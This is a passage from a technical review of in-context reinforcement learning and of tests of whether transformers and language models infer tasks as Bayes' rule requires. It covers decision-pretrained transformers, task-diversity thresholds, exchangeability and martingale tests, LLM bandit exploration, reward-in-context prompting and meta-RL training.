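Lin, Bai and Mei (2024), in *Transformers as Decision Makers*, brought algorithm distillation and DPT into one framework. A *context algorithm* produces the records, and an *expert algorithm* supplies the action that the transformer must predict at each step. In algorithm distillation, the two are the same. In DPT, the expert uses knowledge of the task. When the best action is unknown, a third version uses an expert that estimates it from the whole record, including steps not yet in the transformer's input.

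In every version, the best prediction averages the expert's action over what the expert knows and the transformer does not:

$$\pi(a\mid D_{t-1},s_t)=\mathbb{E}\big[\pi_{\text{expert}}(a\mid D_T,\tau)\;\big|\;D_{t-1},s_t\big]$$

Here $D_{t-1}$ is the record so far and $D_T$ is the complete record. In algorithm distillation with complete histories, the average has no effect, so a poor source produces a poor learner no matter how many records there are. In DPT, the missing knowledge is which task it is, so the result is again Thompson sampling.

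Lin and colleagues then asked how many records this takes. Suppose that the network can represent the target policy and that training finds the best fit to n records of T steps. With probability at least 1 − δ, its total reward differs from the target's by at most the order of

$$T^2\sqrt{\frac{\mathcal{R}\,\log(\mathcal{N}T/\delta)}{n}}$$

The number 𝒩 measures how many distinguishable policies the network can represent. The factor R measures how unlikely the target policy's own records are in the training data, whereas C compares how often tasks occur. A model trained on every task can still end up with kinds of records that were rare in training.

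R is 1 for algorithm distillation, because the target is the algorithm that produced the records, but for DPT it can grow exponentially with T. Suppose the algorithm that produced the training records picks between two arms at random, while the target policy is deterministic. Each step then multiplies R by 2, and after 20 steps it exceeds a million. To keep the same guarantee, n would have to grow by the same factor. Lin and colleagues suggest adding records from an algorithm that resembles the target. If half the records come from the target itself, R cannot exceed 2, because any record the target produces is at least half as likely in training as it is under the target.

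They also constructed transformers that exactly implement or closely approximate LinUCB, Thompson sampling and UCB-VI, an exploration algorithm for MDPs. These constructions prove that suitable weights exist, but training may find different weights.

In their experiments, a transformer trained on LinUCB's records performed about as well as LinUCB. A second one, trained on optimal actions in five-armed bandits, closely followed Thompson sampling, as its training target implied, even though Thompson sampling earned less reward than UCB on these tasks. In early experiments, the trained transformers also did badly when the reward distribution changed or the run was longer than in training. Lee and colleagues' models had handled new reward distributions, so this robustness may depend on the tasks and the training.

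### Preferences in place of rewards

Any observation whose probability differs between tasks can update the posterior, so the evidence need not be a reward. *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (Dong, He and colleagues, 2026) replaced the rewards in the context with comparisons that identify either the better of two actions at each step or the better of two whole episodes.

They generated these comparisons from hidden rewards. At each step, the probability of preferring action a⁺ over action a⁻ was

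$$P(a^+\succ a^-\mid s,\tau)=\sigma\big(A^*_\tau(s,a^+)-A^*_\tau(s,a^-)\big),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $A^*_\tau(s,a)$ is the *advantage* of an action, the expected future reward from taking it now and then following the best policy, minus the expected future reward from following the best policy throughout. In the original room, a visit to the correct side yields 0.8 more expected reward than a visit to the other, so one comparison in favour of the left would raise the probability of task A from 0.5 to σ(0.8) = 0.69. One reward on the left raises it to 0.9. A comparison is weaker evidence here, but the model can use it in the same way.

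The simplest method keeps DPT's loss and its optimal-action labels and changes only the context. A second method, *in-context preference optimization* (ICPO), also removes the labels. It maximises

$$\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big[\log M_\theta(a^+\mid s,D)-\lambda\log M_\theta(a^-\mid s,D)\big]\Big)$$

summed over all comparisons in the training data. The number β sets the scale. In Dark Room, λ is below 1, so the model gains more from making preferred actions likely than from making rejected ones unlikely. Otherwise it could meet the objective by spreading probability over other poor actions.

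For comparisons of whole episodes, Dong and colleagues first train a network to estimate rewards that agree with the comparisons. They add these estimates to the records and train a policy with a method from *In-Context Reinforcement Learning From Suboptimal Historical Data* (2026), which also needs no optimal labels. The policy learns to predict the recorded actions, with more weight on those that appear to have a higher advantage.

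In Dark Room with step-by-step comparisons, ordinary DPT did best overall, and the preference methods matched it only when the context came from a skilled policy. ICPO did better than DPT in a task where a robot arm reaches for a target. Models that used comparisons of whole episodes, which contain less information, did less well. On bandits with 20 arms and only comparisons as feedback, ICPO clearly beat a specialised form of Thompson sampling. However, the arms shared ten hidden features across tasks, which ICPO could learn about in training and the Thompson sampling method did not use.

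Training without rewards and labels still required knowledge of the task. The step-by-step comparisons came from the advantages of the optimal policy, or from an estimate of them for the robot arm, so each one contained information about which action was better in the long run. In Dark Room, one of the two actions offered at each step also came from a policy that sometimes followed the optimal route. This breaks compliance, because the offered actions can reveal the goal before anyone compares them. They reveal more when the policy is more skilled, which may partly explain why the preference methods caught up with DPT on the best data.

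## 2023–2026: tests of whether transformers infer tasks as Bayes' rule requires

Theorem 1 assumes that a decision-pretrained transformer fits its training distribution perfectly, and Xie and colleagues assumed the same of language models. Trained networks only approximate this fit. To find out what they infer in practice, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on linear regression, where the Bayesian answer has an exact formula (*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*).

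In their experiments, the hidden task w is a list of eight numbers. Each example pairs an input x, also eight numbers, with an output y, the dot product of w and x plus noise with variance σ² = 0.25. The transformer sees up to 16 examples and predicts each output from the examples before it. Before training, the researchers drew M tasks from a normal distribution, and every training sequence used one of them. The number M is the *task diversity*.

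### Two predictors with different priors

If the prior contains only the M training tasks, the best estimate of w is their average, weighted by their posterior probabilities:

$$\hat w_{\text{mem}}=\sum_{i=1}^{M}p(w_i\mid D)\,w_i,\qquad p(w_i\mid D)\;\propto\;\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j (y_j-w_i^\top x_j)^2\Big)$$

If the prior is the whole normal distribution that the tasks came from, the best estimate is *ridge regression*:

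$$\hat w_{\text{gen}}=(X^\top X+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}X^\top y$$

Here X contains the inputs so far, y contains the outputs, and I is the identity matrix. Both formulas apply Bayes' rule. The first is the *memorising* predictor, and the second is the *generalising* predictor.

In one dimension, w is a slope and the second formula becomes Σxy / (Σx² + σ²). Suppose training contained only the slopes −1 and 1, every input is 1, and the outputs happen to contain no noise. On a new task with slope 0.5, the first output is 0.5. A slope of 1 misses it by 0.5 and a slope of −1 misses it by 1.5, so the odds are e⁴, or about 55 to 1, in favour of 1. The memorising predictor therefore estimates a slope of 0.96.

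| True slope | Examples | Memorising estimate | Generalising estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (in training) | 1 | 0.999 | 0.80 |
| 1 (in training) | 4 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| 0.5 (new) | 1 | 0.96 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 (new) | 4 | 1.00 | 0.47 |

The memorising predictor is almost exactly right after one example from a training task. On the new task, more examples only increase the weight it puts on the wrong slope, while the generalising predictor approaches the right one.

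### Where the switch happens

With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformers trained by Raventós and colleagues matched the memorising predictor, doing as well as possible on those tasks and badly on new ones. With more tasks, their predictions moved towards ridge regression. At 32,768 tasks, they did as well as ridge regression on new tasks, even those midway between two training tasks. They did this by departing from the memorising predictor, which has the lowest possible training loss.

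The researchers then trained on more sequences while keeping the number of tasks fixed. When the number of tasks was below a certain threshold, this brought the network closer to the memorising predictor, as one would expect, but above the threshold it brought the network closer to ridge regression. The threshold was between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks for the main eight-layer network and near 2¹¹·⁵ (about 2,900) for a smaller four-layer network.

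The transformer still outperformed the memorising predictor on new tasks after the researchers replaced each training task in the predictor's prior with a small cloud of similar tasks, using the cloud size that worked best on new tasks. This tested whether the network was simply blurring together thousands of tasks that it could not store precisely. The threshold grew slowly with the number of dimensions, from roughly 2¹⁴ tasks in 8 dimensions to 2¹⁶ in 32, although the number of tasks needed to cover the space grows exponentially.

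The paper's title calls this behaviour "non-Bayesian" because it does not follow Bayes' rule with the prior over the training tasks, though it does with a broader prior. Nobody gave the network that broader prior, so something about the training must favour it.

### Fit against complexity

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain the switch as a trade-off. The memorising predictor fits the training data better, but it needs a list of all the tasks, so it is more complex. They model a network's prediction as a mixture:

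$$\text{prediction}=\sigma(\eta)\cdot\text{memorising}+(1-\sigma(\eta))\cdot\text{generalising},\qquad \eta=\gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L-\Delta C$$

The function σ turns the log odds η into a probability, and N is the number of training steps. ΔL is the memorising predictor's advantage in average training loss, and ΔC is its extra complexity. The researchers estimated complexity by compressing each predictor's code and data, and raised the result to the power β. They fitted α, β and γ to the networks' predictions.

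Early in training N is small, so the simpler predictor dominates. As training continues, the evidence for the memorising predictor accumulates and can outweigh its complexity. The network then loses an ability it had, a phenomenon known as *transient generalisation*. Setting η to zero gives the time of the changeover:

$$N^*=\Big(\frac{\Delta C}{\gamma\,\Delta L}\Big)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

If α were 0.5, doubling the extra complexity would make the changeover take four times as long. Adding training tasks increases ΔC. It also shrinks ΔL, because a dense enough list of tasks gives nearly the same predictions as the full distribution.

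Wurgaft and colleagues tested the model on regression, on a classification problem, and on predicting the next ball drawn from one of many urns. With three fitted parameters for 11 training runs, the model explained about 97 per cent of the variation in the regression networks' predictions. It did about as well in the other two settings. It also captured the effect of network size. Wider networks memorised more, as if they were penalised less for complexity. However, the test sequences all came from training tasks, so the close fit does not show that the model predicts behaviour on new tasks.

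The account also casts doubt on the idea of a fixed threshold. In the urn experiments, even networks trained on many tasks kept moving slowly towards the memorising predictor. The apparently permanent switch seen in 2023 may have been a changeover too slow to detect.

### Two circuits

A mixture of two predictors could describe a network's behaviour without corresponding to anything inside it. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) looked inside two-layer transformers and found a separate circuit for each predictor. They had trained the transformers on sequences from a fixed set of *Markov chains*, each defined by a table of the probabilities of moving from any of ten states to any other.

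The generalising circuit is an *induction head*, a mechanism already known from language models. It finds earlier occurrences of the current state in the context and averages what came next. It does not store a list of chains or infer which one produced the context.

The memorising circuit, which Gibson and colleagues call a *task recognition head*, identifies the chain. It converts each pair of neighbouring states into a vector λ, averages these vectors over the context, and combines the average φ with the current state to predict the next one:

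$$\varphi_n=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda(s_{i-1},s_i),\qquad \hat p(s_{n+1})=\psi(s_n,\varphi_n)$$

Averaging over pairs suits Bayes' rule because the log probability of a sequence under any chain is a sum over the sequence's pairs. When the researchers inserted φ from a chain B sequence while the network was processing a sequence from chain A, the network predicted according to B's table. Simple decoders recovered the posterior probabilities of the chains from φ better than they recovered the transition probabilities.

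This is the most direct evidence for gating so far. Earlier experiments on task vectors in language models did not establish whether the vector represents a posterior. In these small networks, the vector represents a posterior and also controls the output. Measuring φ could therefore distinguish leakage from a mistaken inference, but only in a network that memorises.

Gibson and colleagues found two thresholds in the number of chains, each with a different cause. Below about 94 chains, memorisation develops first and the induction head never forms. They confirmed that this threshold depends on how fast each develops. Slowing the induction head's learning roughly doubled the threshold, and speeding up memorisation, by telling the network which chain it was in, raised it tenfold. Between 94 and roughly 7,000 chains, networks generalise first and memorise later. Above 7,000, the researchers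 expect the network never to memorise, because its later layers cannot turn so many different task vectors into the right tables. They extrapolated the 7,000 figure from how the delay before memorisation grew with the number of chains.

### What more diverse training data changes

In these experiments, once the number of training tasks passed the threshold, the network stopped choosing from a list of known tasks and instead estimated what it needed from the context. This removes one of the four failures of gating, in which the true task is missing from the list, but it slows adaptation to familiar tasks. In the one-dimensional example, the generalising predictor needs four examples of a training task to get within 0.06 of a slope that the memorising predictor finds after one.

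Task diversity also has to increase faster than other changes that usually accompany it. More data from the same tasks made generalisation worse below the threshold, and longer training and wider networks favoured memorisation. All the "new" tasks came from the same distribution as the training tasks, so the results don't show whether the models would generalise to tasks of a different kind. Raventós and colleagues add that nobody knows how to divide text into tasks and count them, so it is hard to tell whether a language model is above or below the threshold.

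### Two tests that work for any prior

A network that doesn't match the memorising predictor may still be applying Bayes' rule with a different prior. Two further tests avoid this problem because they are valid for any prior.

Both are easiest to see in a drug trial, an example that *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) uses to motivate them. Suppose the drug's cure rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and two of the first three patients recover. The next patient then recovers with probability 0.6, as with two heads and a tail under the rule for coins, regardless of which of the three did not recover. Reordering independent evidence must leave the answer unchanged, a property called *exchangeability*.

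A predictor that counts the latest patient twice can make different forecasts from the same three results, depending on their order. If the third patient recovered, it acts as if it had seen three recoveries in four patients and predicts 4/6 = 0.67. If the third patient was the one who did not recover, it predicts 3/6 = 0.5.

The other test is the *martingale property*: the average of tomorrow's beliefs, weighted by how likely each is today, must equal today's belief. From 0.6, a recovery would raise the Bayesian forecast to 4/6 and a failure would lower it to 3/6. The average is

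$$0.6\times\tfrac46+0.4\times\tfrac36=0.4+0.2=0.6$$

The double-counting predictor also fails this test. After a failure and then two recoveries, it forecasts recovery with probability 0.67. Another recovery would move the forecast to 5/7 and a failure to 3/7, so its average next forecast is 0.67 × 5/7 + 0.33 × 3/7 = 0.62. If it predicted the missing patients' outcomes and then used those predictions as data, its forecast would fall on average, even though there were no new patients. Falck and colleagues call such changes "introspective hallucinations".

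The order test is valid only where order carries no information. Wakayama and Suzuki (2025), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, prove that order does not matter for independent examples, and note that it may matter if the task drifts or if earlier results determine which inputs come next. Networks can learn this difference. In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026), models fine-tuned on psychology experiments gave nearly the same predictions regardless of order when people had judged unrelated sets of objects, but their predictions changed with order when each offer of money depended on the person's previous answer.

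A transformer that reads from left to right can still be largely insensitive to the order of its examples. In *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* (2026), such a model hardly changed its predictions when the researchers shuffled 20 examples of a classification problem, and its predictions stayed close to the exact Bayesian answer.

### Language models in 2024

Falck and colleagues applied the martingale test to Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and several OpenAI models up to GPT-4. Each prompt stated that the data were independent draws from one distribution and listed, for example, 50 coin flips. The model then continued the list, typically 200 times. If the martingale property holds, the average value should be the same early and late in the continuations. The researchers compared any drift in this average with the range of drift in a Bayesian model's continuations.

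In the coin-flip tests, most models stayed within that range when they continued a sequence by 25 flips, though GPT-4 often did not. Many drifted out of it when they continued for 100 flips. With numbers from a normal distribution, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed in the main experiment. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed when given a list that described, in words, imaginary patients with a symptom and a disease.

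The long continuations are the weakest part of this evidence, as Falck and colleagues partly acknowledge. A model with a 1 per cent chance of going off course at each step will do so in 22 per cent of 25-flip continuations and 63 per cent of 100-flip continuations. A failure over 100 steps may therefore reflect one rare error instead of a general fault in how the model weighs evidence. The failures on normally distributed numbers are harder to explain this way, because they appeared in continuations half as long as the data.

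A separate test measured the models' uncertainty about a coin's bias. For a Bayesian model, the square of this uncertainty falls in inverse proportion to the number of flips. It fell more slowly for Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 was also overconfident after few flips. The largest GPT-3 model and Mistral came closer to the Bayesian rate. Falck and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning, which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had undergone, is one reason these two models did worse than GPT-3 on coins.

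A failure shows that the model does not treat the data as interchangeable. A perfectly Bayesian model could also fail if it gave some probability to a coin whose bias changes over time, or to the repeating patterns that GPT-3.5 detected in Bigelow and colleagues' experiments. The prompt ruled out such possibilities, so the models at least did not fully take its description of the task into account.

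### Decision-pretrained transformers in 2026

Chen and colleagues applied both tests to in-context reinforcement learning. The tests are fairer for decision-pretrained transformers than for language models, because the researchers control the training tasks and know that order never matters in them. The small, four-layer networks trained on 80,000 five-armed bandits, whose payouts were either normally distributed or always 0 or 1, and on 800,000 bandits with ten related arms.

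For a bandit with normally distributed payouts and known noise, the posterior depends only on each arm's number of pulls and total reward. Payouts of 0.2 and 0.8 are therefore the same evidence as two payouts of 0.5. For an arm with mean μ, the squared errors add up to 2μ² − 2μ + 0.68 for the first pair and 2μ² − 2μ + 0.5 for the second. The difference doesn't involve μ, so it cancels in Bayes' rule.

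The researchers changed contexts in two ways that preserve these totals. They sorted the pulls from lowest to highest reward, or they replaced each arm's rewards with random ones that had the same average. They compared the network's action probabilities before and after each change, averaged over 5,000 contexts. DPT failed every test, for all three kinds of bandit and at every context length, whether or not it had collected the data itself. The largest *p-value*, the probability of so large a difference arising by chance, was 0.0002, and many were below 10⁻¹⁰⁰.

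Such p-values establish that a difference exists but reveal little about its size. Suppose the change in an arm's probability varies between contexts with a standard deviation of 0.1. Over 5,000 contexts, an average shift of one percentage point would then be seven standard errors from zero, with a p-value of about 10⁻¹². The changed contexts are also unlike anything in training, so a network can fail on them even if it is nearly Bayesian on typical data. Bandit rewards do not arrive in ascending order, and the replacement rewards varied almost twice as much around their average as real ones.

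The martingale test requires a network that can generate rewards. DPT cannot, so Chen and colleagues trained two variants that can. DPT′ predicts the best arm and its reward, and GDPT predicts the next pull and reward in records of Thompson sampling. Starting from a few fixed contexts, each network continued the record 5,000 times, and the researchers checked whether its average action probabilities stayed the same. DPT′ failed in every case, and GDPT failed in all but two.

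The result for DPT′ is less informative than it looks, because even an ideal version would fail. Suppose that one arm is known to pay out half the time, while another pays out either 90 or 10 per cent of the time, with equal probability. The ideal network picks the uncertain arm with probability 0.5. Because it learned to predict the reward of the *best* arm, it then generates a payout with probability 0.9, as if its choice had proved that the arm is good. A payout raises the arm's probability of being best to 0.9 and a miss lowers it to 0.1. The average after one generated step is

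$$0.5\times(0.9\times0.9+0.1\times0.1)+0.5\times0.5=0.66$$

instead of 0.5. This is the self-delusion that Ortega and colleagues described in 2021, built into the test. GDPT learned from rewards that followed ordinary pulls, so its failures are better evidence of faulty inference.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether sensitivity to order caused the problem. They rebuilt DPT and DPT′ so that order could not affect the output, but both networks still failed when the rewards changed, and DPT′ still failed the martingale test.

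Despite these failures, the networks often made good decisions. On bandits with normally distributed rewards, GDPT lost about as little reward as Thompson sampling, whether it collected its own data or received a fixed dataset. DPT′ came close on fixed datasets. Yet the networks' action probabilities differed from those of Thompson sampling. Such differences can have little effect on reward. If two arms have average rewards of 0.70 and 0.69, moving 20 percentage points of probability from the better arm to the worse one lowers the average reward by only 0.002 per pull. If a network always takes its most probable action, it chooses the same arm whether it gives that arm a probability of 0.7 or 0.6.

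### What "approximately Bayesian" can mean

No network in these studies has to match Bayes' rule exactly to be useful, so the size of its errors matters more than their existence. Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, propose to measure them as extra prediction loss. If b is the Bayesian prediction and q the model's, the average extra loss for an order g of the examples splits into two parts:

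$$\mathbb{E}_g\,\mathrm{KL}(b\,\|\,q_g)=\mathrm{KL}(b\,\|\,\bar q)+J$$

KL is the average extra loss from predicting q when b is correct, and q̄ is the model's prediction averaged over all orders. J is the average extra loss from using a single order instead of q̄. In the drug trial, the predictor that counts the latest patient twice has an average extra loss of 0.019 bits. Nearly all of it is in J, because the predictor's forecast averaged over orders is 0.61, close to the correct 0.6. A perfect forecast has a loss of 0.97 bits, so an obvious violation of exchangeability raises the loss by about 2 per cent.

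Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models did similarly well on coin flips. After 256 flips, the 7-billion-parameter model lost 0.020 bits per prediction and the 14-billion-parameter model 0.011, after a small correction to avoid zero probabilities. The predictions were closer to Bayes' rule than to the plain share of heads so far, especially after few flips. Still, a loss of 0.020 bits is not negligible. The smaller model had lost some of the information in its context, since its probability of heads was off by about four percentage points on average, while the share of heads in 256 flips of a fair coin is typically within about three points of one half.

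"Approximately Bayesian" can describe low extra loss on typical data, which Chlon and colleagues found, or decisions that earn nearly as much as posterior sampling, which Chen and colleagues found. It can also mean exact inference under an unexpected prior, which is how Wurgaft and colleagues interpret generalising networks. They argue that it is more useful to ask under which assumptions a network is Bayesian. A network can fit any of these descriptions and still fail both invariance tests.

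All of these tests are limited as evidence about gating because they concern averages. An average extra loss of 0.02 bits could come from a small error in every context or from an error of one bit in one context out of 50, and neither average loss nor average reward would show which. In the second case, the network would nearly always identify its task correctly but would occasionally give a wrong task a lot of influence.

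## 2024–2026: language models that learn from reward in their context

Distilled agents and decision-pretrained transformers learn from reward because researchers trained them on thousands of records of actions and rewards. A general language model is trained mostly on ordinary text, so it is less obvious that its answers should improve when its prompt contains its earlier attempts and a score for each.

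If a language model's performance improves when its context includes rewards, the model may be recognising a familiar task or learning an unknown one. Pan and colleagues drew this distinction for labelled examples.

### Bandits and the failure to explore

In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 on a bandit problem with five buttons. The best button gave a reward with probability 0.6 and the others with probability 0.4. The prompt described the game and listed every earlier press with its reward.

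In more than 60 per cent of runs with the plainest prompt, GPT-4 abandoned the best button early and never came back to it. A *greedy* rule, which tries each button once and then always presses the one with the highest average, can fail in the same way. If the best button gives no reward on its first press and at least one other button gives one, the best button's average is 0 and the other's stays above 0, so the rule never presses the best button again. This happens with probability 0.4 × (1 − 0.6⁴), or about 35 per cent. Thompson sampling and UCB hardly ever failed like this. When the researchers asked GPT-4 for a probability for each button instead of a single choice, it did the opposite and kept pressing all five about equally often.

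The only combination of model and prompt that worked was GPT-4 with a prompt that hinted that it should explore, asked it to reason step by step, and replaced the list of presses with a count and an average reward for each button. With this prompt, GPT-4 never pressed the best button in the second half of 3 per cent of its 200-press runs. With the raw list instead, this happened in 12 per cent of runs.

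The summary helped, so GPT-4 may have had trouble interpreting the evidence as well as gathering it. Harris and Slivkins (2025), in *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?*, tested the two skills separately. To test exploitation, they gave each model the same number of results for each of five arms and asked which arm had the highest average. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 often chose wrongly, especially when the list was long, so misreading the evidence explains part of the failure in 2024. GPT-5-mini was right every time in this simple bandit task.

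Models still had trouble with harder tasks, in which the best action also depended on a description of the situation and the model had to learn an unstated reward rule from past cases. In one such puzzle, linear regression found the best action about 70 per cent of the time, although the true rule was not linear. Every model and prompt the researchers tried, including GPT-5.2, did worse.

In the exploration test, Harris and Slivkins asked a model for a short list of promising options from a very large set, and a standard bandit algorithm then searched the list. With ten films suggested by Mistral 7B, the algorithm earned a total reward of about 735 over 1,000 rounds, compared with 570 for ten random films. The model made its suggestions before any reward arrived, so the improvement came from its prior knowledge of films rather than from learning from reward.

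### Learning labels by trial and error

Monea, Bosselut and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners*, turned text classification into a bandit problem and tested models with 500 million to about 70 billion parameters on it. The model chose a label for each text, and the prompt then recorded whether the choice was right, but did not give the correct label when the choice was wrong. One of the datasets, Banking77, contains bank customers' questions with 77 possible labels.

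The models did not learn effectively when the context contained every earlier attempt, but they improved greatly when it contained only the successful ones. Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy on Banking77 rose from 6.2 to 72.2 per cent when each prompt included a random tenth of the model's past successes. Including all the successes also worked, but accuracy sometimes dropped suddenly before recovering. Random selection made learning steadier, and larger models were steadier and more accurate.

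Ignoring mistakes loses little information here. With 77 equally likely labels, a wrong guess eliminates only one, compared with 76 for a right guess. But these models did worse when the mistakes were included, which would not happen to a sound reasoner. They may treat a question followed by an answer as an example to copy, even when the next line marks the answer as wrong. That would resemble the self-delusion in which a model treats its own action as an expert's.

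Removing the mistakes also leaves the model less to work out, because what remains looks like a set of labelled examples, though the model still had to find those examples by guessing. When the researchers removed or inverted the rewards, the model barely improved, so seeing more questions from the same dataset was not enough.

Because the label names in Banking77 are informative, the rise to 72.2 per cent reflects both task recognition and new learning. Monea and colleagues separated the two by replacing the names with arbitrary numbers, so that only the rewards connected questions to labels. On a dataset with 150 labels, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy rose from 0.8 per cent, about chance, to 27.6 per cent, and without rewards it did not improve. This is clear evidence that a language model can learn an unknown mapping from reward, though doing so is much harder than recognising a familiar one.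 When the prompt began with one correct example of each label, the models came close to the accuracy they reached when given as many correct examples as would fit.

### Scored attempts at longer tasks

Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Is Enough*, kept the failures in the prompt and used more demanding tasks. Their method repeats four steps:

1. The prompt presents the task together with all earlier attempts, each followed by the word "Reward" and a number.
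2. An instruction asks the model either for something different from every earlier attempt or for something that will score higher. In the main version, the two instructions alternate.
3. The model writes a new attempt.
4. A scorer gives it a number, and both go into the next prompt.

In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. GPT-4.1 attempted the puzzles and, with a different prompt, scored each step by whether 24 still seemed reachable. Over 50 rounds, it solved 90 per cent of 100 puzzles at least once. With independent attempts, it solved 49 per cent, even though the researchers used the true answer to pick the best attempt. Self-Refine and Reflexion, two methods in which the model criticises its attempts in words, solved 47 and 44 per cent.

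The advantage was smaller in ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments that provides its own rewards. The best score so far averaged 88 out of 100 with this method, 83 with Self-Refine and 75 with independent attempts. On competition mathematics, the method usually beat both kinds of self-criticism, but for Qwen3 32B in its reasoning mode, Self-Refine did slightly better on one of the two competitions.

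A model that makes 50 attempts will sometimes succeed by luck, so the controls are better evidence of learning than the overall results. Performance fell when Song and colleagues set every reward to zero and when they kept only the last three attempts. In the most useful control, the model had to produce something new each time but received no rewards. Its best result was clearly worse than with rewards, so variety alone does not explain the improvement. The alternating instructions mattered less, since always asking for a higher score worked about as well.

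These controls show that the models use the rewards, but not that they learn an unknown task. The Game of 24 is a familiar task, and the same model made the attempts and produced the rewards, so the rewards helped it search but gave it no information that it couldn't have worked out itself.

To test GPT-4.1 mini on new knowledge, Song and colleagues gave it the titles of 30 papers published after its training data ended and asked it to write their abstracts. The reward was the share of the real abstract's wording that appeared in the attempt. After 200 rounds the score reached 0.59, while the best of 1,024 independent attempts scored 0.44. The reward contained information the model lacked, and the model used it. However, the score does not penalise extra words, so the model could have raised it by writing longer abstracts with more of the field's usual vocabulary, without discovering what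 a paper had found.

Song and colleagues also studied attention in Qwen3 32B. They gave earlier attempts random rewards of 1 or 10, so any effect had to come from the number rather than the quality of the attempt. The reward significantly changed how much attention an attempt received in 597 of 2,048 attention heads, compared with about 102 expected by chance. More than half of the 597 heads attended more to attempts with low rewards. Low rewards therefore do affect the network's attention, although Monea and colleagues found that other models could not make good use of failed attempts.

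### A learning signal inside Llama

A head that reacts to rewards may still contribute nothing to learning. Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, looked for a specific learning signal in Llama 3 70B and then changed it to see what happened. The signal is the *temporal-difference error*, the size of the correction that TD learning makes after each move. For an action a that leads from state s to s′, it is

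$$\delta = r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)$$

where Q(s, a) is the current estimate of the future reward from taking action a in state s.

In the main task, the model first went left or right into one of two rooms, which never gave a reward, and then went left or right again to collect one. Suppose the model has learned that the best choice in one room gives a reward of 1, but it still assigns a value of 0 to the move into that room. With γ = 0.9, the next time it makes that move, the temporal-difference error is 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9. This error raises the value of the first move even though no reward has arrived. An agent that tracked only immediate rewards would have an error of zero and would never learn which room to enter.

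Llama 3 70B often found the best route within 30 episodes, while the 8-billion-parameter version stayed near chance. A TD learner fitted the larger model's choices better than did an agent that based its choices only on immediate rewards, and much better than one that repeated its most frequent actions.

To find the signal, Demircan and colleagues trained a *sparse autoencoder* for each layer, a small network that rebuilds the layer's vectors from a set of features, most of them zero at any one time. This tends to make each feature easier to interpret. They then compared the features with the errors of the TD learner they had fitted to Llama's choices. The best match, in layer 34 of 80, had a correlation of 0.58, so it accounts for about a third of the variation in the error.

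Setting this one feature to zero made Llama earn less reward and behave less like a TD learner. Setting the layer's least correlated feature to zero did not make Llama behave less like a TD learner. Forcing the matching feature to a large negative value instead of zero made features in later layers match both the errors and the Q values less well.

In a second experiment, Llama predicted the moves of TD learners in a five-by-five grid. Its predictions were better when the prompt showed the true rewards instead of random ones. Setting four matching features to zero made the predictions much worse, while zeroing four unrelated features made little difference.

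Llama had to learn which route gave the highest reward, because this was not in the prompt. But the task has only four routes, and the researchers chose the actions at random in the first seven episodes. By then the best route has appeared with probability 1 − (3/4)⁷, or 87 per cent, so a model could do well by repeating the episode with the highest reward. The interventions are therefore better evidence for TD learning than the scores are. Similar signals appeared when Llama predicted a random walk through a network of connected points, without any rewards. The mechanism may be a general way of learning what follows what, including when a reward follows.

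### Training for later attempts

*Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (2026) points out that what a language agent learns in this way stays in its context or in an external memory. Training can nevertheless make the agent better at such learning. Three projects trained language models to do this by applying the idea behind RL². Each training example consists of several attempts at one task, and training can credit early attempts for later successes.

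Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, call their method LaMer. The agent, built on Qwen3 4B, gets up to three attempts from the same starting position and stops when it succeeds. After each failure, it writes a short reflection that becomes part of its context. An action at step t of attempt n receives the return

$$G_t^{(n)}=g_t^{(n)}+\sum_{m>n}\gamma_{\text{traj}}^{\,m-n}\,g_0^{(m)}$$

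Here $g_t^{(n)}$ is the reward still to come in the same attempt, $g_0^{(m)}$ is the total reward from a later attempt, and γ_traj was usually 0.6. Ordinary training uses only the first term.

Suppose an agent has two attempts at a task. A cautious plan succeeds 40 per cent of the time and reveals nothing, so a second attempt also succeeds 40 per cent of the time. A probing plan succeeds only 20 per cent of the time, but after a failure the second attempt succeeds 90 per cent of the time. Ordinary training favours the cautious plan, which has a return of 0.4 compared with 0.2 for the probing plan. LaMer favours the probing plan because it also counts the second attempt, discounted by a factor of 0.6. Its return is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.54 for the cautious plan and 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.63 for the probing plan.

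The results follow this pattern. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved by LaMer and by the best ordinary RL method. Sokoban is a box-pushing puzzle, and Webshop is a simulated online shop.

| Environment | Ordinary RL, first attempt | Ordinary RL, within three | LaMer, first attempt | LaMer, within three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 41.6 | 44.1 | 42.4 | 55.9 |
| Minesweeper | 52.0 | 55.1 | 44.1 | 74.4 |
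| Webshop | 73.4 | 75.2 | 67.8 | 89.1 |

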